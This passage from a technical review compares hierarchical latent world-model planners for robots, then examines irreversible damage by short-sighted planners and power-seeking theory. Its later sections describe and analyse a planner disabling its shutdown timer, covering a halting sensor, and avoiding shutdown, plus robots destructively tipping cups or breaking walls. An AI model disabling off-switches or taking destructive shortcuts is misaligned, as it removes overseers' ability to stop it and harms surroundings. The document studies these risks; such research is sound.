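The averages don't show how consistent the results were within each layout. With the cup, HWM succeeded at least four times out of five in seven layouts, once in another and never in the remaining two. It also failed in those two layouts with the box. The flat planner was even more consistent, with all five attempts ending the same way in every layout and drawer task. An operator could therefore learn which layouts fail by testing each a few times, but 50 attempts on ten layouts are little basis for predicting the outcome in a new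 one.

### Longer distances in simulation

The team also built HWM on DINO-WM for PushT and on PLDM, a much smaller world model, for mazes. In PushT the distance is the number of steps between start and goal in a recording, and in the mazes it is the length of the shortest path in grid cells.

| Task | Distance | Flat | HWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 25 steps | 84% | 89% |
| PushT | 50 steps | 55% | 78% |
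| PushT | 75 steps | 17% | 61% |
| Maze | 5–8 cells | 100% | 100% |
| Maze | 9–12 cells | 84% | 95% |
| Maze | 13–16 cells | 44% | 83% |

The maze results are more surprising because the planner had no purposeful routes to copy. The training recordings contained only random movements in 25 mazes, and the tests used 20 different ones. For the longest distances, the coarse level planned 47 coarse steps ahead, or 470 ordinary steps, while the fine level planned 10 ordinary steps ahead for most of the attempt.

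HWM contains two world models instead of one, so its advantage could come from size. However, larger flat models trained to test this did worse than the small one. On PushT at 50 steps, success fell from 55% with 44 million parameters to 35% with 98 million, while HWM reached 78% with 94 million. In the longest mazes, the small flat model scored 63%, a larger one 59% and HWM 83%. Size therefore doesn't explain HWM's advantage. The maze figures are inconsistent, though, because what appears to be the same small flat planner scored 44% in the main results. HWM's gain in the longest mazes could therefore be 39 points or 20.

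Success in the longest mazes fell from 83% to 37% when the coarse level used sequences of ordinary actions instead of compressed macro-actions, because the search had too many numbers to choose.

On the robot, macro-actions could contain too few numbers or too many. With fewer than four, the coarse level often failed to find a valid plan. With many more, it found valid plans, but the first subgoal itself required a detour, so the fine level, which is still greedy, could not reach it. Hierarchy therefore helps only when the coarse level chooses subgoals that a greedy planner can reach.

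### Two scores for the same flat planner

The flat score of 55% on PushT at 50 steps looks very different in another study. Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *JointGV*, tested the version of DINO-WM that its developers had released, with the released search settings. It reached 90% of goals 25 steps away, but only 5 of 50 goals at 50 steps and none at 125. (Their own method, which corrects the world model's predictions with a second model that tracks objects, raised the 5 to 8 or 9.)

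The difference in settings probably explains most of the gap. The released settings suit goals 25 steps away, and Lyu and colleagues deliberately kept them for every distance, so their planner presumably still searched only 25 steps ahead. The HWM team trained its own copy of the model and tuned the search separately for each distance. For goals 50 steps away, its flat planner searched all 50 steps ahead, with 1,200 candidates in each of 30 rounds. Neither paper separates the effects of training and search.

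HWM therefore beat a flat planner that already had a longer horizon and a careful search. The comparison also shows why it is risky to rely on a planner's failures. In a test with the released settings, DINO-WM would appear to almost never reach goals 50 steps away, but a retrained copy with a better-adjusted search reached more than half of them without subgoals.

### When a second level makes planning worse

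Adding a coarse level does not always help. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added one to LeWorldModel, following HWM's design and leaving the original model unchanged. The table shows success on PushT, with the best settings found for each planner and distance.

| Planner | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 94.0% | 52.7% | 18.0% |
| Two levels, free search for macro-actions | 89.3% | 38.7% | 15.3% |
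| Two levels, search near recorded macro-actions | – | 48.7% | 32.7% |
| The same, with all subgoals fixed at the start | – | 64.0% | 22.0% |

The simple version did worse than the flat planner at every distance. The fine level succeeded in 73.3% of cases at 50 steps when the subgoals were real frames from the recorded run, so it was not the main problem. Caselli and colleagues therefore examined the coarse level's predictions for plans of two macro-actions. The squared error for the midpoint was 0.081 with macro-actions from the recordings and 0.347 with those CEM chose. For the end, the error was 0.216 with macro-actions from the recordings and 0.011 with CEM's.

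CEM had thus found macro-actions whose predicted end was almost perfect but whose predicted midpoint, which the fine level receives as its subgoal, was more than four times as far off. When the team turned these subgoals back into images, they were blurred and did not match any position that the block and the pusher could easily reach. The coarse level can accept a detour because its formula scores only the end of the plan, but this also causes the problem with the midpoint.

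The remedy was to start the search from macro-action sequences in the recordings and allow only small changes to them. With this change, the success rate at 75 steps was nearly double the flat planner's. At 50 steps, the change beat the flat planner only when the program also planned all the subgoals once at the start and followed them in order. At 75 steps, following a fixed list was worse than replanning, presumably because the later subgoals were less reliable.

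HWM's clipping serves the same purpose, but it limits each number separately, so four individually ordinary numbers can still form a combination that no recording contains. It is not certain why HWM nevertheless did so much better on PushT, but Caselli and colleagues point to the larger model it used there.

### A separate latent space for each level

HWM's two levels share one latent space, so its coarse level has to match the goal image in full detail. *H-JEPA* gives each level its own latent space. The lowest level is LeWorldModel. Each higher level uses a small encoder to re-encode the latents of the level below, and each of its steps covers twice as much time as a step of that level. All levels train together to make their own future latents predictable, which encourages the higher levels to drop details that change too fast to predict over their longer steps.

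This happened in two navigation tasks. In AntMaze, the higher levels lost the position of the robot's legs but kept the robot's position in the maze. In FourRoom, a second dot moves independently and sometimes jumps to a random place, and the higher levels lost most of the information about it. The effect was weak in PushT and Cube, where everything in the scene changes at a similar speed.

In AntMaze, success rose from 18% with a flat planner to 39% with two levels and 73% with three, then fell to 63% with four. A three-level version of HWM built on the same base reached a little over half of the 73%. The separate latent spaces made little difference in FourRoom and PushT.

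H-JEPA changes the planner's cost as well as its subgoals. To separate the two effects, a further test used a flat planner that had no subgoals but measured its distance to the goal in the latent space of a higher level. With the three-level model, this planner's success rate in AntMaze was at most 22%, compared with 73% for the complete hierarchy. A better cost alone therefore contributed little in AntMaze, whereas it had solved most of the problem in TwoRoom.

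The subgoals helped by making the task solvable by a greedy planner, one that always tries to lower its immediate cost. The team measured how steadily two costs fell over expert runs in the four simulated tasks, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the cost always fell. The distance to the final goal scored between 0.48 and 0.75, and the distance to the next subgoal, taken from the expert's own run, scored between 0.89 and 1.00.

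The separate latent spaces have a consequence that matters for safety. The lowest level still sees the fast details, but the program scores its plans in the latent space above:

$$\left\lVert E^{(2)}\!\left(\hat{z}^{(1)}\right) - \hat{z}^{(2)} \right\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{z}^{(1)}$ is the lowest level's prediction, $E^{(2)}$ the second level's encoder and $\hat{z}^{(2)}$ the subgoal. Anything $E^{(2)}$ drops has no effect on the score. $E^{(2)}$ would probably keep a standing glass, because the glass hardly changes. A person walking through the room is more like FourRoom's second dot, and a plan that ends with the arm in that person's way might score no worse than one that does not. This follows from the formula, but nobody has tested it on a robot.

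A three-level planner failed on PushT, where a two-level planner had done at least as well as the flat one. The likely cause is a lack of training data. Models with more levels need longer recordings, and PushT's are short, so the three-level model could use only 58% of the data available to the flat one, and a four-level model only 14%.

For real robots, the team tested H-JEPA only on recorded video from DROID, a large collection of robot recordings in which the room and the objects change from one recording to the next. At first the model failed completely, because a background that never changes within a recording is the easiest thing to predict, and the encoder kept the background and lost the arm. An extra training term, which makes the model work out the action from two successive latents, solved this. The team then compared the planned path of the gripper with the expert's:

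$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{d(0, \tilde{p}) - d(p, \tilde{p})}{d(0, \tilde{p})}$$

Here, $p$ is the planned path, $\tilde{p}$ is the expert's path, $0$ is a path that never leaves the start, and $d$ measures how far apart two paths are. An arm that stays put scores 0% and a perfect copy of the expert's path scores 100%. Two levels scored higher than one, and H-JEPA scored higher than HWM. But the score only compares the planned path with the expert's, so it does not show whether the gripper would have picked anything up.

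### Subgoals from recordings

Other planners avoid the coarse search and take their subgoals from recorded experience. The simplest method, from *Aim Short to Reach Far*, involves no training. It looks for a recording that starts with a scene like the present one and later reaches a scene like the goal. The frame five steps after the start of that recording becomes the target, and CEM plans toward it with LeWorldModel. After at most five actions, the program looks for a new match.

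The paper also proves that aiming at the final goal can stall a planner even if its model and its search are perfect. In the proof, an agent moves along the curve of points $(s, s^2)$ toward the goal at $s = 2$. Each action raises $s$ by at most 1/8, and the planner looks five actions ahead. Its squared distance to the goal is

$$D(s) = (s-2)^2 + (s^2-4)^2$$

At $s = -1.5$, the distance is 15.3. Five actions can take the agent no further than $s = -0.875$, where the bend in the path has raised the distance to 18.7, so the agent stays put forever even though no obstacle blocks it. It would have to look 17 actions ahead to find a point with a lower distance. With six targets spaced along the curve, the same planner reaches the goal.

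The experiments used four tasks with goals 100 to 150 steps away.

| Task | CEM, final goal | CEM, retrieved target | Replaying recorded actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 7.0% | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| PushT | 2.3% | 69.5% | 51.6% |
| Reacher | 25.8% | 75.8% | 99.2% |
| TwoRoom | 1.6% | 46.9% | 99.2% |
| Average | 9.2% | 59.8% | 83.0% |

On every task, two rounds of CEM with retrieved targets beat thirty rounds aimed at the final goal. On PushT, all 89 successful runs included a detour, and 100 of the 125 failed runs aimed at the final goal ended in a stall.

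In the last column, the program replays the recorded actions without using the world model. This did better than planning on three of the four tasks. As with CriticJEPA, much of the foresight behind these gains came from the recordings. The world model helped when the situation differed from the recorded one. After a disturbance of five actions on PushT, replaying succeeded in only 18.0% of cases, while using the model to choose among eight recorded action sequences succeeded in 47.7%.

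The method also needs the number of steps between start and goal in the original recording, which a robot would not normally have. The program counts this number down to find matches of the right length. Without the countdown, the version that chooses among recorded actions fell from 83.8% to 9.6%.

*FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) does away with the goal image as well. It adds a second model, the latent planner, trained on successful PushT demonstrations. From the current latent, this model predicts what the scene should look like 25 steps later, and LeWorldModel then plans the actions. When the goal was the end of a demonstration and the start was 75 steps earlier, the success rate was 91.8%, compared with 3.5% for the flat planner. From random starting positions, it was 82.4%, compared with zero. With 200 demonstrations instead of 8,318, it was still 76.2%.

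These figures are not comparable with HWM's 61%, because every demonstration ended with the block in its proper place, while HWM had to reach arbitrary scenes from the middle of a recording. The latent planner has learned one task and would need new demonstrations for another. In this respect, it resembles an imitation policy that outputs pictures instead of movements, and its typical failures are also similar. In some, the pusher drifted too far from its position in the subgoal and never recovered, and in others the predicted subgoal did not contain the pusher.

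*WARP-JEPA* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the levels of H-JEPA but replaces the gradient search that chooses the plan at each level. Small networks propose 32 plans at the top level and 16 at each lower one, and the unchanged world models pick the best. CriticJEPA works similarly, but its generators learn only to reproduce recorded actions, while WARP-JEPA's networks also learn to lower the predicted cost. Across 30 H-JEPA models, success rates rose by up to 33.3 percentage points. Attempts ran about 10 to 19 times faster on the long tasks and three times faster on Cube.

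The original search could get stuck in a local minimum, and a bad plan at the top level then gave every lower level a bad subgoal. It could also exploit errors in the world model. On PushT, its plans had a predicted cost of 16.9, compared with 73.7 for the learned proposals, but it solved only 42% of the tasks, while the learned proposals solved 48%. Its actions were also much further from the recorded ones.

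Several groups have thus improved hierarchical planners by keeping them close to recorded behavior. Their aim was higher success rates, but this may also make the robot's actions more ordinary. How much protection this gives depends on the recordings, since copying careless demonstrations produces careless actions. HWM's maze results also show that a coarse search can assemble routes that no recording contains.

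### Distant goals that remain out of reach

Hierarchical planners still fail more often as the goal gets farther away, especially when they must push or grasp something. HWM missed 39% of PushT goals at 75 steps, and the best two-level version of LeWorldModel missed about two thirds. On the real arm, HWM failed every attempt at two of the seven drawer tasks and at two of the ten layouts for moving an object. Hierarchical planners do better at navigation, but three-level H-JEPA still failed in about a quarter of its AntMaze attempts, and Zhao and colleagues traced most of its failures there to latent traps.

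Manipulation is probably harder partly because it needs more precision. A one-centimetre error in a subgoal hardly matters in a corridor, but it can make the gripper miss the object. Higher levels of the planner also have less to simplify in these tasks, because the block, the cube and the arm all move at similar speeds.

The "distant" goals in the robot tests were still close by everyday standards. HWM's coarse level on the real arm was trained on segments of at most four seconds, and each task involved moving one object or one drawer. None of these planners has been shown on a physical robot to clear a table or do any other task that takes minutes and requires moving several objects in the right order.

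## What short-sighted planners damage when they fail

A planner that cannot reach a distant goal still moves the robot until someone stops it or time runs out. Success rates do not measure what those movements do to the robot's surroundings. Hu (2026) tested this directly in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, a single-author study separate from the work on SCALE. In its simulated tasks, a wrong move can permanently ruin the scene.

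### Four tasks with irreversible mistakes

| Task | What the agent does | Irreversible event |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | Pushes a cup along a line of length 1, by 0.06 (light push) or 0.12 (hard push) | A hard push tips the cup with a probability of 80% |
| Cliff | Walks on a 6 by 6 grid with seven cliff cells | The agent enters a cliff cell |
| Sokoban | Pushes a box on a 6 by 6 grid | A push reduces the number of cells the box can still reach |
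| Pendulum | Balances a pole | The pole leans more than 1 radian (57°) and falls |

After a tip or a fall, no action has any effect. In Sokoban, the agent can still move after a push that limits where a box can go, and nothing in the image marks the loss. A box in the interior can still reach all 36 cells, but a box against a wall can reach only the six along that wall, and a box in a corner is stuck.

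Hu trained four encoders on 50,000 steps of random actions, using the same network and type of predictor for each. One encoder used Hu's own training objective, Sense, and another used LeWorldModel's. The other two used standard methods that stop an encoder from giving all images the same latent. One of these was VICReg, which penalizes latents that vary too little, and the other was a target network, a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

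With goals three steps away, the planner could try all 125 possible action sequences. It succeeded in 96% to 100% of trials with LeWorldModel's objective and in 98% to 100% with VICReg, and no irreversible events occurred. Hu then moved the goals farther away, up to 40 steps (15 in Pendulum), while the planner still looked three steps ahead and replanned after every action. A trial failed if time ran out or an irreversible event occurred. The table shows the failure rates for the farthest goals.

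| Task | Other three encoders | Sense |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | 38–52% | 0% |
| Cliff | 41–76% | 1% |
| Sokoban | 29–68% | 4% |
| Pendulum | 49–65% | 33% |

With the other three encoders, most failures in Cup and Cliff were irreversible. The planner tipped the cup or walked off the edge rather than just running out of time.

The likely reason is that when one of the 125 sequences ends at a nearby goal, its cost is close to zero, so the planner chooses it over any sequence that tips the cup. If the goal is out of reach, the planner chooses the sequence that lowers the cost most, which favors hard pushes because they move the cup twice as far as light ones.

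These goals were closer than "40 steps" suggests, because Hu generated them by taking random safe steps, which often double back. On an open 6 by 6 grid, even opposite corners are only ten moves apart.

Hu also replaced the learned predictor with the true physics. In Cup, where a hard push tips the cup with some probability, the program simulated every sequence eight times and averaged the scores. The failure rates hardly changed. With LeWorldModel's encoder, the planner failed in 54% of Cup trials and 42% of Cliff trials, and with VICReg in 46% and 41%. With Sense, failures stayed near zero. For a plan with one hard push, about six of the eight simulated cups tip over, so the planner had the information it needed, but its cost function did not penalize a tipped cup.

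### Walking off a cliff

In a second test, the agent looked only one step ahead and always took the action whose predicted latent was nearest to the goal. Hu used every pair of start and goal in Cliff where the direct path crosses the cliff.

| Encoder | Reached the goal | Fell | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target network | 2% | 48% | 50% |
| VICReg | 0% | 32% | 68% |
| LeWorldModel | 0% | 64% | 36% |
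| Sense | 87% | 0% | 13% |

LeWorldModel and VICReg have the same success rate, zero, but the agent fell twice as often with LeWorldModel.

The test also shows why stalling looked harmless in earlier examples. A short-sighted agent behind a wall stalls because the wall blocks its way. If the detour leads around a cliff instead, nothing stops the agent from taking the direct route over the edge. Whether a greedy planner stalls or does damage depends partly on what lies between it and the goal.

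### Why a tipped cup can look close to the goal

Let $d^\star(s, g)$ be the smallest number of actions that lead from scene $s$ to scene $g$, or infinity if no actions do. In Cup, one push can turn an upright cup into a tipped one, but the distance back is infinite. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) proves that no symmetric distance can exactly represent $d^\star$ when the two directions differ, because it assigns the same value to both directions. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) makes the same point and names obstacles, irreversible dynamics and contact as typical causes of the difference.

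A symmetric distance could still keep the planner away from tipped cups if the encoder placed them far from upright ones. But the three other encoders in Hu's study mixed tipped and upright cups, because their training didn't require them to separate the two.

Sense uses a directed distance, which counts only the numbers that are larger in the second latent than in the first:

$$d(x \to y) = \sum_i \max(0,\; y_i - x_i)$$

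The planner scores a plan by adding the distance from the predicted latent to the goal and the distance back. In the following example, each latent is an invented pair of numbers. The ordinary encoder represents only the cup's position along the table, while the Sense encoder also lowers both numbers when the cup tips. For simplicity, the example uses the sum of the absolute differences as the ordinary distance.

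| Scene | Ordinary latent | Distance to goal | Sense latent | Round trip to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (5, 5) | 6 | (5, 5) | 6 |
| Light push, upright | (6, 4) | 4 | (6, 4) | 4 |
| Hard push, tipped | (7, 3) | 2 | (2, 1) | 7 |
| Goal, upright | (8, 2) | 0 | (8, 2) | 0 |

With the ordinary latents, the planner chooses the hard push, because the tipped cup is closest to the goal. With the Sense latents, tipping the cup is worse than doing nothing, so the planner chooses the light push. The directed distance from the start to the tipped cup is 0, and the distance back is 3 + 4 = 7.

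The encoder learns this arrangement from the order of events. For each frame $z_b$ in a batch of 256, the program picks a random later frame $y_b$ from the same recording. The encoder then has to place $y_b$ closer to $z_b$ than the later frames chosen for the other 255:

$$\ell_b = d(z_b \to y_b) + \ln \sum_{k=1}^{256} \exp\bigl(-d(z_b \to y_k)\bigr)$$

Training lowers the average of $\ell_b$ over the batch. The first term shrinks as the frame that actually followed moves closer, and the second shrinks as the other frames move farther away. In the recordings, tipped cups sometimes follow upright ones, but never the reverse. Without any labels for harmful events, training therefore shortens the distance from upright to tipped and lengthens the distance back.

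The round-trip score is symmetric because it is the sum of the absolute differences between the two latents. Direction matters only during training, when a symmetric distance would force a compromise between pulling the two scenes together and pushing them apart. A directional distance lets the encoder do both by giving tipped cups lower numbers.

Hu tested this by training an otherwise identical version with a symmetric distance. On the farthest goals, 33% of its Cup trials and 7% of its Cliff trials ended in an irreversible event, compared with none for Sense. So direction was essential in Cup, while much of the improvement in Cliff probably came from training on the order of events. The Cup result also supports the earlier concern about repaired cost functions that measure time symmetrically, although Hu did not test those methods.

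In Pendulum, the direction did not help the planner. The pole fell in 22% of trials with Sense and in 20% with the symmetric version. Yet the return distance in Sense ranked a random irreversible step as harder to undo than a random ordinary one 95% of the time, compared with 39% for LeWorldModel, which is worse than guessing. Momentum may explain why the planner did not benefit. A pole that is already moving fast may be impossible to save, and three steps cover only 0.3 seconds.

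### What the result depends on

All of these results come from one author and from small simulations. The images in the four tasks measure 32 by 32 pixels, and Hu trained each encoder three times. The LeWorldModel version in these tasks has the same training objective as the published model but uses a much simpler encoder and learned from random actions. The failure rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a real arm would break something, but the results do show that a planner can fail destructively even when its predictions are perfect.

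Sense needs training recordings that include accidents. Random actions tip many cups, so the encoder's training data contained plenty of them. A robot would need recordings in which objects break, or at least in which comparable things go wrong. Sense also bases irreversibility on what never happens in the recordings, so the encoder could treat opening a drawer as irreversible if people only ever opened it. Like the ordinary goal distance, Sense cannot protect objects outside the camera's view.

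No cost function, even one based on a good distance, can penalize an accident that the world model fails to predict. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives an example in which a world model wrongly predicts that a robot entering an unfamiliar failure region will then jump back to a safe place.

### Earlier measures of side effects

AI safety researchers were trying to measure irreversible side effects well before latent planners became common. They usually subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward. The simplest penalty depends on whether the agent can still return to a baseline state, such as the one that would have resulted if it had done nothing. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of these measures, points out that this penalty treats all irreversible actions as equally bad.

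Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a graded measure. They first define how reachable a state $x$ is from a state $s$:

$$R(s; x) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(s;x)}\right]$$

$N_\pi(s;x)$ is the number of steps that a way of acting $\pi$ needs to get from $s$ to $x$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at $x$ and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with the baseline $s'$:

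$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\left(0,\; R(s'; x) - R(s; x)\right)$$

Hu's Sokoban task shows the difference. With no discounting and only the box's position counted, pushing the box from the interior to a wall makes 30 of 36 cells unreachable, for a penalty of 0.83. Pushing it further into the corner makes another five unreachable, for a penalty of 0.14. The simple penalty would be the same for both pushes.

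Attainable utility, another measure in the review, tracks changes in how well the agent could pursue a fixed set of other goals, counting both gains and losses.

The sum over all states is practical only in small worlds, so later work estimated irreversibility from data. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) trains a function that tends to increase along transitions that are hard to reverse, and penalizes the agent for such increases. In Sense, the sum of a latent's numbers works similarly but falls when something irreversible happens.

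The main difference is that relative reachability penalizes the loss of options whether or not the agent needs them for its task, while Sense penalizes an accident only if it takes the scene farther from the goal image. If the goal image shows a tipped cup, Sense favors tipping it.

Other methods teach the program explicitly which outcomes are bad. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a simulated arm has to lift a green block from between two red ones, and a failure classifier identifies scenes in which the red blocks have fallen over. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) train a similar classifier on rendered images of permitted and forbidden scenes, so the robot does not need to have accidents first. These methods require someone to decide in advance what counts as damage.

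Such a classifier can only use what the encoder has kept. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure this by grouping similar latents and actions into cells and computing the overlap, the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If a cell has nine safe transitions and one unsafe one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all ten to avoid the unsafe one. In a simulated navigation task, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels had the lowest overlap of the three designs they compared and let the planner reach the most goals.

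### What trials on real robots record

Few reports on real robots with latent planners count collisions, dropped objects or repeated contact. For V-JEPA 2-AC, Assran and colleagues give success rates and describe two typical causes of failed grasps: the gripper misses the rim of the cup, or its fingers are not open wide enough for the box. Either error could knock the object over, but readers can't tell from a success rate whether that happened.

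In the robot tests of *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, the flat planner failed 125 of its 135 attempts without subgoals. The tables record each of these only as a failure. The paper mentions one broken object, but only to explain why some results are missing. It reports that the robot destroyed the drawer during the drawer test with Octo, so the team could not run the other two policies on it. Octo is a policy, so this accident is not evidence of how often latent planners break things. But Octo's 43% success rate for the drawers, which was higher than the flat planner's 30%, does not show the damage.

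Zholus and colleagues report that their smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object, while models with at least 2 billion parameters kept it closed. They did not publish a count of these drops, and they counted an attempt to move an object as a success no matter how often the robot dropped it on the way. In their simulated obstacle task, the reward depended only on the distance between the hand and its target, so a hand pressed against the coffee machine scored the same as one hovering beside it.

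Some recorded failures were mild. In *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026), which also used CEM to plan toward a goal image on a real robot, one push missed the object and another attempt barely moved a cloth. These individual examples do not show how common harmless failures are.

Keeping a more informative record of failures would not be hard. *Receding-Horizon Pushing with Composable Object-Centric Policies* (2026) describes a planner that uses estimated object positions instead of latents. The planner succeeded in 40 of 60 trials on a real tabletop, and the paper sorts the 20 failures by cause. Perception errors caused 12, and the categories for the rest include collisions and objects pushed out of the workspace.

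### Sorting failures by harm

The following classification sorts failures by what happens to the surroundings instead of by which part of the planner caused them.

| Failure | Example | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | The grid agent that waits below the wall | Usually little, unless the arm is holding something hot or heavy |
| Cycling in free space | The TwoRoom dot that stays in one pocket beside the doorway | Wear and lost time, and a risk to anyone who enters the area |
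| Cycling in contact | A hand that keeps pressing against an appliance | Damage that builds up with each contact |
| Moving away | The 26 of Singh's 37 failed runs that ended farther from the goal | Contact with people or objects in places that nobody cleared |
| Irreversible loss | A tipped cup or a fall in Hu's tasks | Damage that neither the planner nor a restart can undo |

The order is only a rough guide, since a robot that moves away in an empty room may do less harm than one that stands still with a pan of hot oil. Failures can also change category. A robot that keeps repeating a motion while touching something may have only a small chance of breaking it each time, but these chances add up, as they do for escaping a trap, so it may eventually cause damage if nobody stops it.

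A time limit helps less with accidents that take a single action than it does with cycling. A limit on the size of each movement would have prevented every tipped cup in Hu's Cup task, because only hard pushes tip the cup. The same limit would have made no difference in Cliff, where the fatal step is no larger than any other.

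## Whether longer horizons lead to more drastic means

The planners that tipped cups and walked off cliffs in Hu's tests planned at most three steps ahead. A planner with a longer horizon may find a safer route, but it may also find drastic means that a short-horizon planner would miss, such as disabling its off switch.

### Means that pay off late

Some drastic actions take extra steps now and help only later. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) classes self-preservation and gathering resources as power-seeking, because both leave an agent better able to achieve its goals. For a robot arm, this could mean fetching a tool or covering the sensor that would halt it. Neither action would immediately make the scene look more like the goal image.

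The earlier grid example, in which the only way past the wall is a ten-step detour, can include such a case. Suppose a timer switches the agent off after six steps unless the agent spends its first step disabling the timer. The world model predicts all this correctly, and the cost function has no term for the timer. When plans tie, the agent picks the one with the fewest moves and makes those moves first.

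If the agent sets off without disabling the timer, the timer stops it after six steps at a cost of 16, compared with 4 for staying put. If it disables the timer first, it reaches each point on the detour one step later. With a horizon of 9, that plan ends at a cost of 4, which is no better than staying put, so the agent doesn't move. With a horizon of 10, the cost falls to 1, so the agent disables the timer and sets off. The shorter horizon therefore protects the timer in this case. The agent disables the timer only because it would otherwise be stopped before it arrives, and it would leave the timer alone if the timer allowed ten steps or more.

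### What Turner and colleagues prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove general results about such incentives. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, always knows which state it is in, and receives a reward that depends on the state. It acts optimally, meaning that it maximises its total reward, with a reward $k$ steps ahead counting $\gamma^k$ times its face value. The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. They define the power of a state $s$ as

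$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total reward the agent can get from $s$ under the reward function $R$, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over possible reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A state has high power if it is a good starting point for many goals. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay or move to one other state and remain there, the power is 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two draws.

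One theorem holds at every discount rate. If going right gives the agent a copy of every option it would have after going left, plus others, then going right is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" here means that, of all the ways to reassign the same rewards to different states, at least as many favour right as favour left. But the theorem requires exact symmetries that few environments have.

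The result about shutdown applies more widely but covers only $\gamma = 1$, where the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that is off stays off, so shutdown is one of many states in which it could end up, and under most reward functions another is better. Similarly, it is optimal for Pac-Man to avoid the ghosts under most reward functions, even those unrelated to the game's normal score.

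A small example shows the effect of discounting. An agent can either switch itself off or enter a hallway with nine rooms, and it can stay in any room forever. Every state has a random reward. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next state counts, so the agent chooses the hallway half the time. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the brief time in the hallway stops mattering, and the agent compares being off with the best of the nine rooms, so it chooses the hallway nine times out of ten.

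However, a discount rate differs from a horizon. At $\gamma = 0.5$, a reward ten steps away still has about a thousandth of its full value, so a large enough reward can determine the choice of plan. With a horizon of 5, that reward has no effect on the choice. Latent planners also score only their last prediction instead of adding up rewards along the way.

A more important difference is that the theorems are about how many reward functions favor avoiding shutdown, whereas a latent planner's cost function is already known. If someone switches the arm off once the cup is in place, the scene still matches the goal image, so the planner has a reason to prevent a shutdown only while the task is unfinished.

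Turner and colleagues caution that most real tasks are only partly observable and that trained agents rarely act optimally. They conjecture that agents accumulate resources when $\gamma$ is close to 1, but do not prove it. Some of their findings suggest the opposite. Optimal policies tend not to break a vase right away, because breaking it leaves fewer options. Gaining power is also not always optimal. In one of their small environments, an action that leads to a state with a power of 3/4 instead of 2/3 is optimal for only a third of random reward functions.

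### Long-term planning agents and the replies

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that long-term planning agents have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control, whether or not they learned by reinforcement. Tests are unlikely to reveal this in a sufficiently capable agent. They therefore propose that developers should not be permitted to build such agents, and that the resources needed to build them should be strictly controlled.

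The timer example supports part of this. An operator who tests the agent only on goals it can reach within six steps will never see it touch the timer, however long its horizon is. But to interfere with the timer, the agent needs both a long horizon and a world model that predicts what the timer does. The training data for a model trained on videos of an arm moving objects may not include anyone switching the arm off. The condition "sufficiently capable" is therefore important to the argument.

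*Position* (2025) proposes basing regulation instead on the sequences of actions that an agent carries out autonomously. In robots that replan, these sequences can be much longer than the planning horizon. V-JEPA 2-AC, for example, plans one action at a time but could in principle act for hours without human involvement.

The main replies to Turner and colleagues come from the philosopher David Thorstad. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that keeping options open is very different from seizing power over people. It might even favour leaving people in place, since removing them leaves fewer agents to interact with. Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions, because designers do not choose them at random. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave.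 By the same counting argument, most agents would now choose to enter Dreamland. Either this conclusion is wrong and the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, or adding a Dreamland is an easy way to make agents harmless.

This objection works well for latent planners, because the number of other possible scenes doesn't affect their goal distance. A reply that works less well for them comes from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which argues that an agent may find power useful for one goal and still not pursue it, because it has other goals that it won't sacrifice. V-JEPA 2-AC has only one goal, so nothing else in its cost function could keep it from seeking power.

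*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a later theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. The theorem takes a reward function that makes shutting down optimal and swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. If $\gamma$ is high enough, shutting down is no longer optimal, so this theorem also depends on the agent caring about the distant future. To conclude that agents will probably avoid shutdown, Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training makes every reward function that fits the training data equally likely. Thorstad rejects this assumption because trained systems carry over what they have learned to similar situations.

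Thorstad adds that an agent that cares about people's wishes would take a request to shut down as a sign that continuing might do harm. That may be true of some agents, but a planner that only compares scenes with a picture cannot take a request into account.

These replies seriously weaken the claim that far-sighted agents generally seek power, but they don't affect the narrower point that a planner can discover a means with a delayed payoff only if some part of the planner looks far enough ahead.

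### A wall that breaks

Drastic means do not always take long to work. If the grid had no timer and one push broke the wall cell ahead, the agent could push, step into the gap and step onto the goal, taking three steps instead of ten. The goal image shows the wall intact, so breaking it would add 2 to the cost.

| Horizon | Stay put | Break through | Walk round | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 5 | Stays put |
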